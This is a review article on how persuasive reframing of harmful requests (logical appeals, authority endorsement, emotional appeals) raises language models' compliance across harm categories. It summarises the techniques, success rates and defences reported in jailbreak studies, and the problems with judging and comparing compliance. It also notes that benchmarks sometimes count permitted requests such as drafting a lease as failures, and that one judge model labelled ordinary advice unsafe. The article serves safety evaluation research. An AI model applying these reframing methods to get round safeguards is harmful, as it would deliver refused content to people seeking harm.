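# How persuasive reframing of harmful requests affects language models' compliance across harm categories

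## What persuasive reframing is and how harms are sorted into categories

Persuasive reframing rewords a request to a language model, adding an appeal meant to make compliance seem right without changing what is requested. The appeal may be an argument, a claim of authority or a story that arouses pity. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse many harmful requests that users state directly, but researchers have found that they grant some of the same requests when an appeal is added. Persuasive reframing is a form of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

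The requests in these studies range from fraud and weapons to suicide, false news and unlicensed legal advice. Researchers group them into harm categories by subject or by type of damage.

### Why chat models refuse

Refusal comes mostly from training. A model that has only learned to predict text may well comply with a request for a racist tweet, so developers train it further. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) name the two usual steps in *SORRY-Bench*, a test of which unsafe requests models refuse. In instruction tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good answers, and for some requests the good answer is a refusal. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers in which a rater has marked one as better. The trained model tends to decline requests that resemble the training cases. This tendency isn't a rule that anyone can look up, and the wording of a request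 can matter as well as its content.

Many products add a second layer around the model. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes separate classifiers that read a conversation and block it when they detect something unsafe. These filters cover some subjects more than others. OpenAI's *Privacy and policies* help pages describe additional checks on biological and cybersecurity requests, which can delay or withhold an answer. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, real-time safeguards may block outputs in certain domains, and a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. Testing a finished product in one of those domains may therefore measure the filter, while a test on medical advice, for example, probably measures the model.

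Developers set out what they want to prevent in usage policies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid weapons development, the sexual exploitation of children, real-money gambling, academic dishonesty and political campaigning. Some bans follow the law, and OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements* lists uses that Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits. But a usage policy binds the user, who can lose access for breaking it, and a ban on a use does not guarantee that the model will refuse. For example, a request for an essay on the causes of the First World War usually does not show whether a student will hand it in.

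### What counts as persuasion

The textbook definition in Noba's *Persuasion* covers any process in which a message changes what people believe, how they feel about something or what they do. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, use a narrower definition from communication research, in which the sender pursues a purpose through communication and leaves the recipient free to say no, which rules out coercion. Applying the idea to a language model does not require settling whether the model has beliefs, because the studies record its behaviour, specifically whether it gives the answer.

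Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam also define the set-up formally. They start with a harmful request *q* and persuasion techniques *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ. Rewriting *q* once with each technique gives *k* new requests, *q*\*₁, …, *q*\*ₖ, each of which must mean the same as *q*. The model's answer to the plain request, which has no persuasive appeal, is the baseline.

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024), on which much of the later work builds, explains its techniques with the harmless example of persuading someone to quit smoking. The speaker's goal is the same in every version. The plain request is "Please quit smoking." In the paper's logical appeal, the speaker names diseases that smoking makes more likely, says each cigarette shortens life by 11 minutes, and argues that quitting undoes some of the damage. An authority endorsement would cite a trusted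 source, for instance by saying that the World Health Organization and your own doctor both tell smokers to stop. Social proof would point to other people, such as the half of your colleagues who smoked and gave up last year.

It is harder to keep the request the same when it is harmful. When Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 apply a logical appeal to a question about self-harm, the model produced a request for healthy ways of coping, a different question that any model should answer. Some of the successful rewrites they print change the request more subtly, asking how something generally works when the plain request asked for a guide or a finished text. If a model answers the softer question, the softening is part of the reason, but it is hard to say how large a part.

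Other jailbreaks change the form of a request or add text to it, without changing the reasons for granting it. Translating the request into a language with little training data, or encoding it in a cipher, makes it less like the text on which the model learned to refuse. Other methods add machine-optimised text. GCG, a well-known example, uses a model's gradients (the same quantities that guide training) to search for a string of characters that makes compliance more likely when appended to the request. The string usually reads as gibberish. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam measured perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes harder for a language model to predict, and found scores of about 15,900 for GCG's prompts and about 24 for their own persuasive ones.

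Persuasion is much harder to separate from role-play, which tells the model to be someone, and from fictional frames, which place the request in an invented scene. Three annotators checked 240 of the rewrites by Zeng and colleagues and judged that 223 applied the intended technique properly. They also found 24 that asked the model to take on a persona, 21 in which the writer posed as someone else and 19 that built an imaginary world. Some of this overlap comes from the techniques themselves, since misrepresentation lends itself to a false professional role and framing can easily become fiction.

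Other researchers define persuasion differently. Giarrusso and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven families, one of which is persuasion, and they put a claimed research purpose under impersonation and fictional scenarios. Yet the logical appeals that Zeng and colleagues print often cite an academic or educational purpose, so the same message can count as persuasion in one study and as fiction in another. Giarrusso and colleagues also classify a claim to have administrator rights as privilege escalation, although it looks like an appeal to authority. They do count simply repeating an instruction as persuasion, even though repetition contains no argument. Requests that haven't been reworded can also include persuasive framing. One such request in SORRY-Bench, in the topic on making drugs and weapons, opens with the user's supposed profession.

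In a comparison between harm categories, exactly where a study sets the limits of persuasive reframing probably matters less than whether it applies the same limits to every category. That is difficult when some subjects suggest a professional pretext much more readily than others.

### Two inventories of techniques

The shorter of the two lists in common use is the work of the social psychologist Robert Cialdini. He drew up six principles from the ways in which salespeople, fundraisers and other professionals get people to say yes, and later added unity as a seventh. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam, who built their test prompts on this list, give them roughly as follows:

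- Reciprocity: people tend to return favours.
- Commitment: people try to stay consistent with the position they first took.
- Social proof: people do what others do.
- Scarcity: people value a thing more when there is little of it.
- Liking: people give way more easily to someone they like.
- Authority: people feel a duty towards those in positions of authority.
- Unity: people respond to an identity they share with the speaker.

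Zeng and colleagues compiled the longer list from psychology, communication research, sociology and marketing. It has 40 techniques grouped into 15 strategies. (The text of the preprint has 13 strategies, a figure that later papers repeat, but the table contains the same 15 in both versions.) For example, the information-based strategy consists of evidence-based persuasion and logical appeal. The credibility-based strategy has expert endorsement, authority endorsement and non-expert testimonials, and the emotion-based strategy has positive emotional appeals, negative emotional appeals and storytelling. Each technique comes with a definition and an example about quitting smoking.

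Zeng and colleagues call 31 of the techniques ethical and nine unethical, depending on whether they harm the person being persuaded. The nine include threats, false promises and rumours. Threats are hard to reconcile with a definition of persuasion that excludes coercion, and other lists have the same problem. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues propose 42 techniques grouped into seven strategies, and asked 164 people in the United Kingdom how they saw them. Respondents saw persuasive techniques as covert and fairly harmless, and manipulative or coercive ones as overt and harmful, but some techniques fitted both descriptions.

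Test prompts also only partly reproduce a few techniques from human conversation. Foot-in-the-door ordinarily means getting someone to agree to a small request and then making a larger one, which takes at least two exchanges. Zeng and colleagues tested it in a single message, as they did every other technique on their list.

### Where the harm categories come from

There is no standard list of harms. Zeng and colleagues derived 14 categories from OpenAI's usage policy at the time: illegal activity, harm to children, hate and violence, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, adult content, political campaigning, privacy violation, unauthorised legal practice, tailored financial advice, unauthorised medical advice and high-risk government decisions. They split each category into three sub-categories and had GPT-4 write one request for each of the 42 sub-categories. The requests within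 a category can differ widely. Those under illegal activity concern drug smuggling, patent theft and the organ trade, which have little in common except that they are illegal.

Xie and colleagues built their categories more laboriously, first pooling those of ten earlier datasets and splitting vague headings such as "illegal activities". GPT-4 then sorted the datasets' requests into the draft list, and four of the researchers read those that did not fit and added or split categories. They repeated this process until none of the four wanted another change. The final list has 44 topics in four domains: hate speech (5 topics), crimes and torts, or civil wrongs (19), potentially inappropriate topics (15) and potentially unqualified advice (5). They gave every topic the same number of requests, ten, because the older datasets leaned heavily towards subjects such as fraud and sexual content and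 had only about a third as many requests on self-harm.

The two lists divide the same ground quite differently:

| Subject | Zeng and colleagues, 14 categories | Xie and colleagues, 44 topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violence | Hate, harassment and violence; physical harm | Violent crimes; terrorism; threats; several others |
| Fraud | Fraud and deception; economic harm | Fraud and scams; financial crimes; false advertising |
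| False information | No category of its own | Fake news; conspiracy theories; false common knowledge |
| Self-harm | No category of its own | Self-harm; promotion of unhealthy behaviours |
| Drugs | Part of illegal activity | Manufacture and distribution, together with bombs and guns; drug use under unhealthy behaviours |
| Legal advice | Unauthorised practice of law | Legal consulting advice |

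Zeng and colleagues classify a request about a Ponzi scheme as economic harm and a request for false claims about a senator's voting record as political campaigning. Readers who want to know how persuasion affects "misinformation" therefore have to look at the paper's figures for political campaigning.

Both lists also mix grave crimes with matters that many people would not call harmful. The 44 topics of SORRY-Bench include terrorism and crimes against children, but also the promotion of religion (one request is for a tweet in favour of Christianity) and legal advice (one is for a lease contract for a house in New Jersey). Developers disagreed over such topics at the time. OpenAI's guidelines allowed advice on adult content, for example, while Anthropic's did not. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this, and made the list so fine-grained partly so that users could skip whatever they consider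 permissible.

Developers keep changing their usage policies. OpenAI's changelog has 14 entries between February 2021 and October 2026, the earliest about a ban on tweet generators. Its current rule on licensed advice is aimed at people who build or offer tools that give such advice to others without a professional's involvement. Anthropic allows its models to contribute to legal, medical and financial advice if a qualified person reviews the result and the recipient knows that AI was involved. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbid campaign messages at scale but permit help with a speech that a person will deliver. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* describes rules that leave room for legitimate political discourse and research. A model that helps draft a campaign speech today may be doing what its developer intends, but a benchmark from 2024 could still score the answer as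 a failure.

A rise in compliance under "legal advice" therefore means something different from an equal rise under "child-related crimes". Compliance also has less room to rise in some categories, since a model that already drafts a lease for anyone who asks can't be persuaded to do so more often. The experiments have to establish whether a persuasive appeal raises compliance by about the same amount for every kind of request, or whether its effect depends on the request.

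## How compliance is scored and how categories can be compared

To compare how well persuasion works across harm categories, researchers have to judge whether the model complied in each of thousands of answers. The crudest method is to search each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every answer without them as compliance. This keyword matching takes almost no computation, but it counts an answer as a refusal when the model apologises and then does what the user asked, and as compliance when the model writes something useless without apologising.

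### From keywords to graded scores

Most recent studies use a model judge, a language model that receives the request and the answer and returns a verdict. The simplest verdict is yes or no. Xie and colleagues instruct their judge to ignore disclaimers and count an answer as compliant only if the user could get substantial help from it. A yes/no verdict hides partial compliance, because the judge must score an answer that gives half of what the user wanted as either compliant or not.

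Graded scales distinguish partial compliance from refusal and full compliance. The human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of model judges, used five levels: open refusal, evasion, partial compliance with large gaps or caveats, compliance with reservations, and full compliance. The audit counted the top three levels as harmful. Zeng and colleagues also used five levels but counted only the highest as a success, while Meincke and colleagues, who tested persuasion against matched control prompts, used three. The cut-off can change how categories compare. If a model tends to hedge its medical advice but refuses outright to discuss weapons, a lenient cut-off raises the medical compliance rate but does not change the weapons rate.

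Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, went further and scored how useful an answer would be to someone with a harmful aim. Their judge decides whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5 and rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The StrongREJECT judge gives a score of 0 to a refusal and to a willing answer with no specific or convincing content. Souly and colleagues compared its scores, and those of several older methods, with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores from keyword matching were on average 0.484 higher than the human ratings, and scores from the StrongREJECT judge were 0.012 higher.

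Souly and colleagues explained much of the gap by showing that jailbreaks often yield poor answers. They ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so any change in score had to come from the quality of the answers. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusal in ordinary models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. These jailbreaks also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. Persuasive rewriting was one of the exceptions that the researchers considered effective, which is plausible for a method that leaves the request in ordinary prose.

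*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) separately measures whether the model answers and how many of its answers are correct. The loss of quality from jailbreaking has since become much smaller in strong models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that jailbroken Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7%.

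Success rates and informativeness can differ widely within one study. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam report both for plain requests, using refusal phrases to judge success and the StrongREJECT scale to score informativeness. Llama 3 has a success rate of 20% but an average informativeness of 0.019, so the answers counted as successes must average less than 0.1. Gemma 3 has a success rate of 2.12% and an average informativeness of 0.095. If only its successes were informative, that average could not exceed 0.021, so some of the answers counted as failures must have contained useful material.

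### How well judges agree with people

Xie and colleagues ran one of the larger tests of judges. Six of the researchers labelled 7,040 answers as compliance or refusal. Half the answers were to the plain requests in SORRY-Bench, and half were to reworded, translated or encoded versions. The team used 2,640 of the labels to train judges and the other 4,400 to test them.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

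kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters because 69.6% of the answers were refusals. A judge that labelled every answer a refusal would agree with the human labels about 70% of the time, but its kappa would be zero. Xie and colleagues multiply kappa by 100, so perfect agreement is 100. Agreement among the human labellers averaged 90.5.

| Judge | Kappa × 100 | Refusals recognised | Compliant answers recognised |
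| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword matching | 37.3 | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 52.5 | 97.2% | 48.5% |
| WildGuard | 60.6 | 73.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78.9 | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on the human labels | 81.0 | 91.1% | 93.4% |

Xie and colleagues used the small fine-tuned model as the judge for their benchmark because it does slightly better than GPT-4o and costs far less to run. GPT-4o misses about a fifth of the compliant answers, while the fine-tuned model mislabels about 9% of refusals as compliance. The fine-tuned model would therefore report a compliance rate of about 9% in a category where the target model never complies.

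Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general relation. If *a* is the true compliance rate, *t* the share of compliant answers that the judge recognises and *f* the share of refusals that it mistakes for compliance, then the expected measured rate is

*ta* + *f*(1 − *a*)

In their example, two systems each comply half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. The measured compliance rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge more often mistakes compliance for refusal in the first system and refusal for compliance in the second.

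The same formula applies to a plain request and its persuasive version. If *t* and *f* stay the same, the measured lift is the true lift multiplied by (*t* − *f*), so the judge shrinks every category's lift by the same factor. But persuasion may change *f*. Xie and colleagues warn that a model may respond to a persuasive request with a bulleted list that looks like compliance but doesn't deliver what the user asked for. Suppose a model complies with 5% of requests both before and after persuasion, and a judge with GPT-4o's error rates mistakes 3.5% of refusals for compliance before persuasion and 13.5% afterwards. The measured rate would rise by 9.5 points even though compliance had not changed. The kappas in the table pool all prompt types, so they don't show how often judges mistake refusals of persuasive prompts for compliance.

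### Whether judges err more in some categories

How well model judges agree may depend on the kind of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six model judges the same answers and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for chance. One set of requests concerned violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. The other concerned advice in regulated fields such as finance, and automated decisions about people. When the judges rated whether English answers were safe, alpha was 0.60 for the first set and −0.04 for the second, which is no better than chance. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it.

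Part of this contrast arises because the model that wrote the answers mostly refused the violent requests, and a flat refusal is easy to recognise, but it almost never refused to give advice. The study also had no human labels, so it doesn't show which judges are right when they disagree about advice. Still, two studies that rely on different judges could report quite different rates for financial advice, even if they had the same answers.

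The judge's instructions also affect the score. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) used the same judge, Anthropic's Sonnet, with 12 versions of its prompt that differed only in wording. The measured harmful rate changed by as much as 24.2 points. It changed most for copyright and not at all for harassment.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the worst results. It compared established judges with human labels for 6,642 answers and found that the judges did little better than chance on average, with accuracy that varied by harm category, attack and model under test. This conflicts less with the kappas above than it seems to, because the audit included only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. Human raters found only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful. (The paper seems to have swapped the percentages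 printed beside the two counts.) The audit therefore describes how judges handle doubtful answers. These are the answers that matter for comparing categories if persuasion produces more of them in some categories than in others.

A judge can also make more errors under attack than at baseline. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on Chinese requests in seven categories. They compared the verdicts with reference labels that several models produced and experts checked in samples. For plain requests, disagreement was below 8% in 40 of the 49 combinations of judge and category. It rose in 45 of the combinations after the researchers transformed the requests. It then lay between 14.2% and 23.6% in every category for six of the judges, excluding one that labelled most answers unsafe. The transformations included acrostics, encodings and role-play, which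 distort an answer more than an appeal to authority would. How much persuasive rewrites increase judges' errors in each category is still an open question.

### Percentage points, odds ratios and ceilings

Even with a perfect judge, "equally effective" could mean several things. Suppose persuasion raises compliance from 2% to 22% in one category and from 50% to 70% in another. Both rates rise by 20 percentage points, but the first is now 11 times as high as before and the second only 1.4 times as high.

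Statisticians often compare odds instead, meaning the compliance rate divided by the refusal rate. In the first category, the odds rise from 0.02/0.98 to 0.22/0.78, an odds ratio of about 13.8. In the second, they rise from 1 to 0.70/0.30, a ratio of about 2.3. Another measure is the share of the possible gain, (after − before) / (1 − before). If the model still grants every request it granted before, this is the fraction of refusals that persuasion overturned.

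| Compliance before and after | Lift in points | Rate ratio | Odds ratio | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% to 22% | 20 | 11.0 | 13.8 | 20% |
| 50% to 70% | 20 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 40% |
| 90% to 96% | 6 | 1.07 | 2.7 | 60% |

The third row shows a ceiling effect. A category that starts at 90% compliance can't rise by more than 10 points. It looks nearly immune to persuasion when measured by lift, although persuasion overturned more than half of its initial refusals.

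The right measure depends on the question. The lift in percentage points, multiplied by the number of such requests a model receives, estimates how many more harmful answers it will give. Odds ratios are better for testing whether persuasion reduces a model's tendency to refuse by the same amount in every category, because they account for the fact that compliance can't go below 0% or above 100%. However, when the baseline is low, a small change in it can greatly change the odds ratio. If the category that rose from 2% to 22% had 50 requests, the model complied with one before persuasion and 11 after. If it had complied with two before persuasion, the odds ratio would fall from 13.8 to 6.8, while the lift would only fall from 20 points to 18.

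Yang and colleagues faced this choice when they compared models. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of unsafe answers was 21.5 percentage points higher in their transformed set than in the plain set, and Qwen3.5's was 10.75 points higher. But DeepSeek's rate was 7.4 times its plain-set rate, while Qwen's was 12.6 times, because Qwen's plain-set rate was only 0.93%. They advise caution with the ratios for that reason.

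A high baseline can also mean that the requests were never very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a benchmark with baselines of 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content. One request that the benchmark lists as forbidden is for an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. The researchers judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly permissible.

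### Extra attempts

Many studies count a request as a success if any of several attempts works, which raises the rate with or without persuasion. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much this can matter by sending 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its output more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. The requests came from an earlier study, whose best jailbreak reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts, although the two figures come from different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend repeating plain requests in this way as the baseline for any method that gets several attempts.

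Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam rewrote each of 520 harmful requests seven times, once for each of Cialdini's principles of persuasion, and counted a success if any of the seven rewrites worked. They tried each plain request only once. They also report results for logical appeal alone, a persuasion technique listed by Zeng and colleagues.

| Model | Plain request, one attempt | Any of seven rewrites | Difference in points | "Gain" as printed | Logical appeal alone |
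| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna | 19.42% | 71.73% | 52.31 | 72.93% | 70.96% |
| Llama 2 | 1.54% | 27.69% | 26.15 | 94.44% | 30.96% |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 45.77% | 25.77 | 56.30% | 42.31% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.12% | 30.4% | 28.28 | 93.04% | 33.85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.35% | 65.96% | 44.61 | 67.64% | 72.5% |
| Phi-4 | 0.77% | 29.42% | 28.65 | 97.39% | 39.23% |

The printed "gain" is easy to misread because it is the rise in percentage points divided by the persuasive rate. Vicuna's gain of 72.93%, for example, is 52.31/71.73. Phi-4 has the largest gain by this measure, although its rise in percentage points is little more than half of Vicuna's.

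On Vicuna, seven independent attempts that each succeeded about 16.5% of the time would also produce a total of 71.73%. Since a single plain request succeeded 19.42% of the time, persuasion would have made each attempt slightly less effective if the attempts were independent. But they probably are not, because most rewrites of an easy request will work and nearly all rewrites of a hard one will fail. Extra attempts then add less, so the average rewrite must have succeeded more than 16.5% of the time to reach the same total. If all seven rewrites of a request always succeeded or failed together, the rate per attempt would be 71.73%.

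For three of the models, the average rewrite worked more often than the plain request, whether or not the seven attempts were independent. Seven attempts can at most multiply the success rate by seven, so the average rewrite must have worked at least 4.2% of the time on Phi-4, 4.0% on Llama 2 and 4.3% on Gemma 3. All three figures are above the models' plain-request rates, which for Phi-4 was 0.77%. For Vicuna, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, the minimum calculated this way is too low to show whether the average rewrite did better.

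The logical appeal column helps with those three. If each request had only one rewrite in that column, as the description suggests, a single persuasive attempt raised Vicuna's rate by more than 51 points. On four of the six models, logical appeal alone did better than the seven principles together. A different program wrote the logical appeal rewrites, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result makes it unlikely that extra attempts account for most of the rise.

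Extra attempts are a more serious problem for comparisons between categories, because they raise some categories' rates more than others. Seven independent attempts without persuasion would raise a per-attempt compliance rate of 1% to about 7%, 10% to 52%, and 80% to nearly 100%. The increases are about 6, 42 and 20 percentage points. A chart of them would show large differences between categories that persuasion did not cause.

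The judge's mistakes accumulate as well. If a model refuses all seven versions of every request, and the judge independently mistakes 3.5% of refusals for compliance, the judge will report at least one success for 22% of the requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* documents this problem with an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, the attack appeared to be the most successful but fell to last place after correction for false positives. The paper suggests collecting several positive verdicts for each request instead of stopping at the first.

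### How many requests a category contains

If a model complies with five of SORRY-Bench's ten requests in a category, the 95% confidence interval for its true compliance rate runs from about 24% to 76%. If it refuses all ten, the interval still extends up to 28%. If the true rate were 50% in each of two categories, a gap at least as large as three compliant answers versus seven would still occur about 12% of the time. Testing 44 categories at the usual 5% threshold should produce about two apparent effects by chance alone.

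A lift within one category is somewhat easier to detect, because the same requests are tested before and after reframing. The result depends on how many of them change from refusal to compliance or back. With ten requests, at least six would have to change to compliance, and none the other way, for the lift to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

More rewrites of the same requests provide less information than the same number of new requests would. Zeng and colleagues use three requests per category and 40 techniques, so rewriting each request once with each technique would give 120 prompts per category. But the 40 prompts based on one request share its subject, its seriousness and whatever the model learned about it in training. A standard formula for clustered data estimates the equivalent number of independent prompts by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the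 number of prompts per request and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. With a correlation of 0.3, the 120 prompts are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and if all the rewrites of a request had the same outcome, they would be equivalent to three.

Repeated rewrites can give a precise estimate of how a model responds to those three requests, but they can't show whether the three represent the category. Probably no three requests could represent a category as mixed as "illegal activity", though a larger set would represent it better.

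### When the rewrite asks for something else

All of these calculations depend on the persuasive version asking for the same thing as the original request. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam instructed their rewriting model to preserve the original intent, but they report no check that it did. Zeng and colleagues' annotators mainly checked whether each rewrite applied the intended technique.

A common safeguard is to judge the answer against the original request rather than the reworded one. Xie and colleagues do this with both their human labellers and their model judge. StrongREJECT also gives its judge the original request. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) proposes finer classes of answer and counts an answer as "successful" only if it is relevant to the original aim, detailed and accurate.

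Judging a response against the original request shows whether the user got what they wanted, but not why the model provided it. Suppose the original request is for a finished leaflet urging people to stop smoking, and the persuasive rewrite asks how such leaflets work. A general explanation would count as a failure because the user wanted a leaflet. But the model might add a sample leaflet to illustrate its explanation. The judge would then correctly record compliance, and the researcher would credit the persuasive appeal, although the milder question may have led the model to comply. To separate the two causes, the researcher would also have to send the milder question without the appeal.

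Requests are probably easier to soften in some categories than in others. Harmful requests about fraud or medicines are close to questions people ask for ordinary reasons, such as how a fraud works or what a medicine does, and a full answer to those questions may contain much of the information the harmful request was meant to obtain. A request for a threatening message to a particular person has no similar innocent version. If a rewriting model shifts requests towards the innocent question wherever one exists, measured compliance will differ between categories for reasons that have little to do with how persuasive the appeal was.

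## The experiment that crossed forty persuasion techniques with fourteen risk categories

In January 2024, Zeng and colleagues released the first direct test of how persuasive reframing affects compliance across harm categories. They tried each of their 40 persuasion techniques on GPT-3.5 with requests from each of their 14 harm categories. OpenAI has long since replaced that model, so the exact success rates are now mainly of historical interest. The design still matters because later researchers have borrowed both the techniques and the categories.

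### The scan

Each category had three requests. A language model rewrote every request 20 times with every technique, which gave

14 categories × 3 requests × 40 techniques × 20 rewrites = 33,600 prompts

The experiment used 2,400 prompts for each risk category, with 60 for each combination of category and technique. GPT-3.5 received each prompt as a single message. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, using OpenAI's usage policy and a scoring rubric. Only a 5 counted as success. An answer that scored 4 counted the same as a flat refusal, so the results don't show partial compliance.

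The success rate in this scan is the share of prompts that worked. Unlike an attack success rate, it doesn't go up just because the researchers tried a request many times.

GPT-3.5 refused the plain requests in all 14 categories but gave some top-scoring answers in each when persuasion was used. Persuasion worked best for fraud and deception, followed by illegal activity. GPT-3.5 resisted better on hate, harassment and violence, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to clearer definitions in existing guidelines on toxic language. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were the most effective techniques, working more than 60% of the time in some categories, while threats were much less effective.

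The baseline was close to zero in every category, so each category's success rate is roughly its increase over the baseline. The scan therefore avoids the ceiling effects that make other comparisons hard to interpret.

### When the best appeal depends on the request

Logical appeal worked very well on requests in the unauthorised practice of law category but less well on those in political campaigning. Negative emotional appeal, which plays on feelings such as fear or guilt, worked better on political campaigning than on unauthorised practice of law. The effect of a technique therefore depends on the risk category, which statisticians call an interaction. Zeng and colleagues concluded that developers can't solve the problem by blocking a few techniques.

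The interaction also makes it hard to put the categories in a single order. A category's overall success rate is a weighted average of its rates under the separate techniques:

overall rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₄₀*r*₄₀

Here *r* is the success rate with one technique and *w* is that technique's share of the prompts. In the scan every *w* was 1/40, so threats counted as much as logical appeal. Real users probably don't use the techniques equally often, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that some, such as emotional appeals, are more popular.

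The weights given to each technique can change which risk category has the higher overall success rate, even when the model is the same. In an invented example, logical appeals work on 60% of legal requests and 20% of political ones, while emotional appeals work on 10% of legal requests and 30% of political ones. If users make logical appeals 80% of the time and emotional appeals the other 20%, the overall rates are 50% for legal requests and 22% for political ones. If those proportions are swapped, the rates are 20% for legal requests and 28% for political ones.

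The strength of the interaction is uncertain. The contrast between law and politics comes from only six requests, three in each category. The scan also covered 560 combinations of category and technique, so some reversals would appear by chance.

### The second study

Zeng and colleagues then tested five models on 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. In each trial, they went through the 40 techniques one at a time, each in a new conversation, until the judge gave an answer a 5. Within three trials, they succeeded with 68% of the requests on Llama 2, 86% on GPT-3.5 and 88% on GPT-4, but with none on Claude 1 or Claude 2. After ten trials, the rates for Llama 2 and the two GPT models were between 92% and 94%.

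These attack success rates allow up to 120 attempts per request, so the judge's false alarms could add up. If the judge independently misread 1% of refusals, a model that refused everything would appear to fail on 70% of the requests. This is unlikely, because each Claude model received 6,000 prompts in three trials and no response scored a 5. The judge must therefore have recognised firm refusals almost perfectly. It may have been less reliable with answers that engaged with the request but provided little harmful information.

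Despite the Claude models' zeros, hand-written jailbreak prompts built around invented scenes succeeded against Claude 2 in 376 of 3,850 attempts. Researchers have since tested later Claude models with matched controls.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to persuade, since GPT-4 complied more often than GPT-3.5 within one trial and within three. This seems like weak evidence, because 88% and 86% of 50 requests differ by only one request (44 versus 43).

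 After ten trials GPT-3.5 was ahead, again by one request.

The second study doesn't break down its results by category, so it can't show whether the scan's ranking of categories holds for the other four models. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) still uses its approach as a test. One of the paper's safety benchmarks consists of 50 persuasive rewrites of AdvBench requests, with each answer scored against the original harmful aim.

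### The missing control

Neither study included a matched control, meaning a prompt of similar length and tone without the persuasive element. A persuasive rewrite is also longer and more polite than the plain request, and it often asks a milder question. Any of these differences could have made GPT-3.5 more likely to answer.

Zeng and colleagues came closest to a control when they tested defences on rewrites from the second study. In one defence, GPT-4 summarised the core question of each message, and the target model received only the summary. In another, a model trained on pairs of rewrites and plain requests tried to recover the plain request.

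| What the target model received | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The persuasive rewrite | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| A summary of its core question | 22% | 42% | 46% |
| An attempt to recover the plain request | 2% | 4% | 2% |

If the summaries removed the appeal, GPT-4 still complied half as often as it did with the appeal, whereas it almost never complied with something close to the plain request. This suggests that many rewrites contained a question GPT-4 was fairly willing to answer anyway, and that the appeal accounts for only part of the effect. The evidence is indirect, because a summary may keep part of the appeal, such as a phrase about academic research or prevention. Zeng and colleagues also don't split these results by category, although rewrites probably soften some kinds of request more than others.

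Another defence was an instruction telling the model that it was not easily persuaded and knew right from wrong. It cut the success rate of persuasive prompts on GPT-3.5 from 94% to 12%. It also cut the success rate of GCG's gibberish strings from 86% to zero, so it probably made the model more cautious in general.

### Other weak points of the design

Each category has only three requests, so one request can determine the category's score. If GPT-3.5 always answered one of them and never the other two, the category would score 33%, regardless of the number of rewrites.

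The category names can also mislead. One of the requests printed under "unauthorised practice of law" is for a fake will in another person's name, which is closer to forgery than to legal advice. The successful response printed under "adult content" is a list of escort directories. Successes in that category and in malware count equally in the scan, though few people would consider them equally serious.

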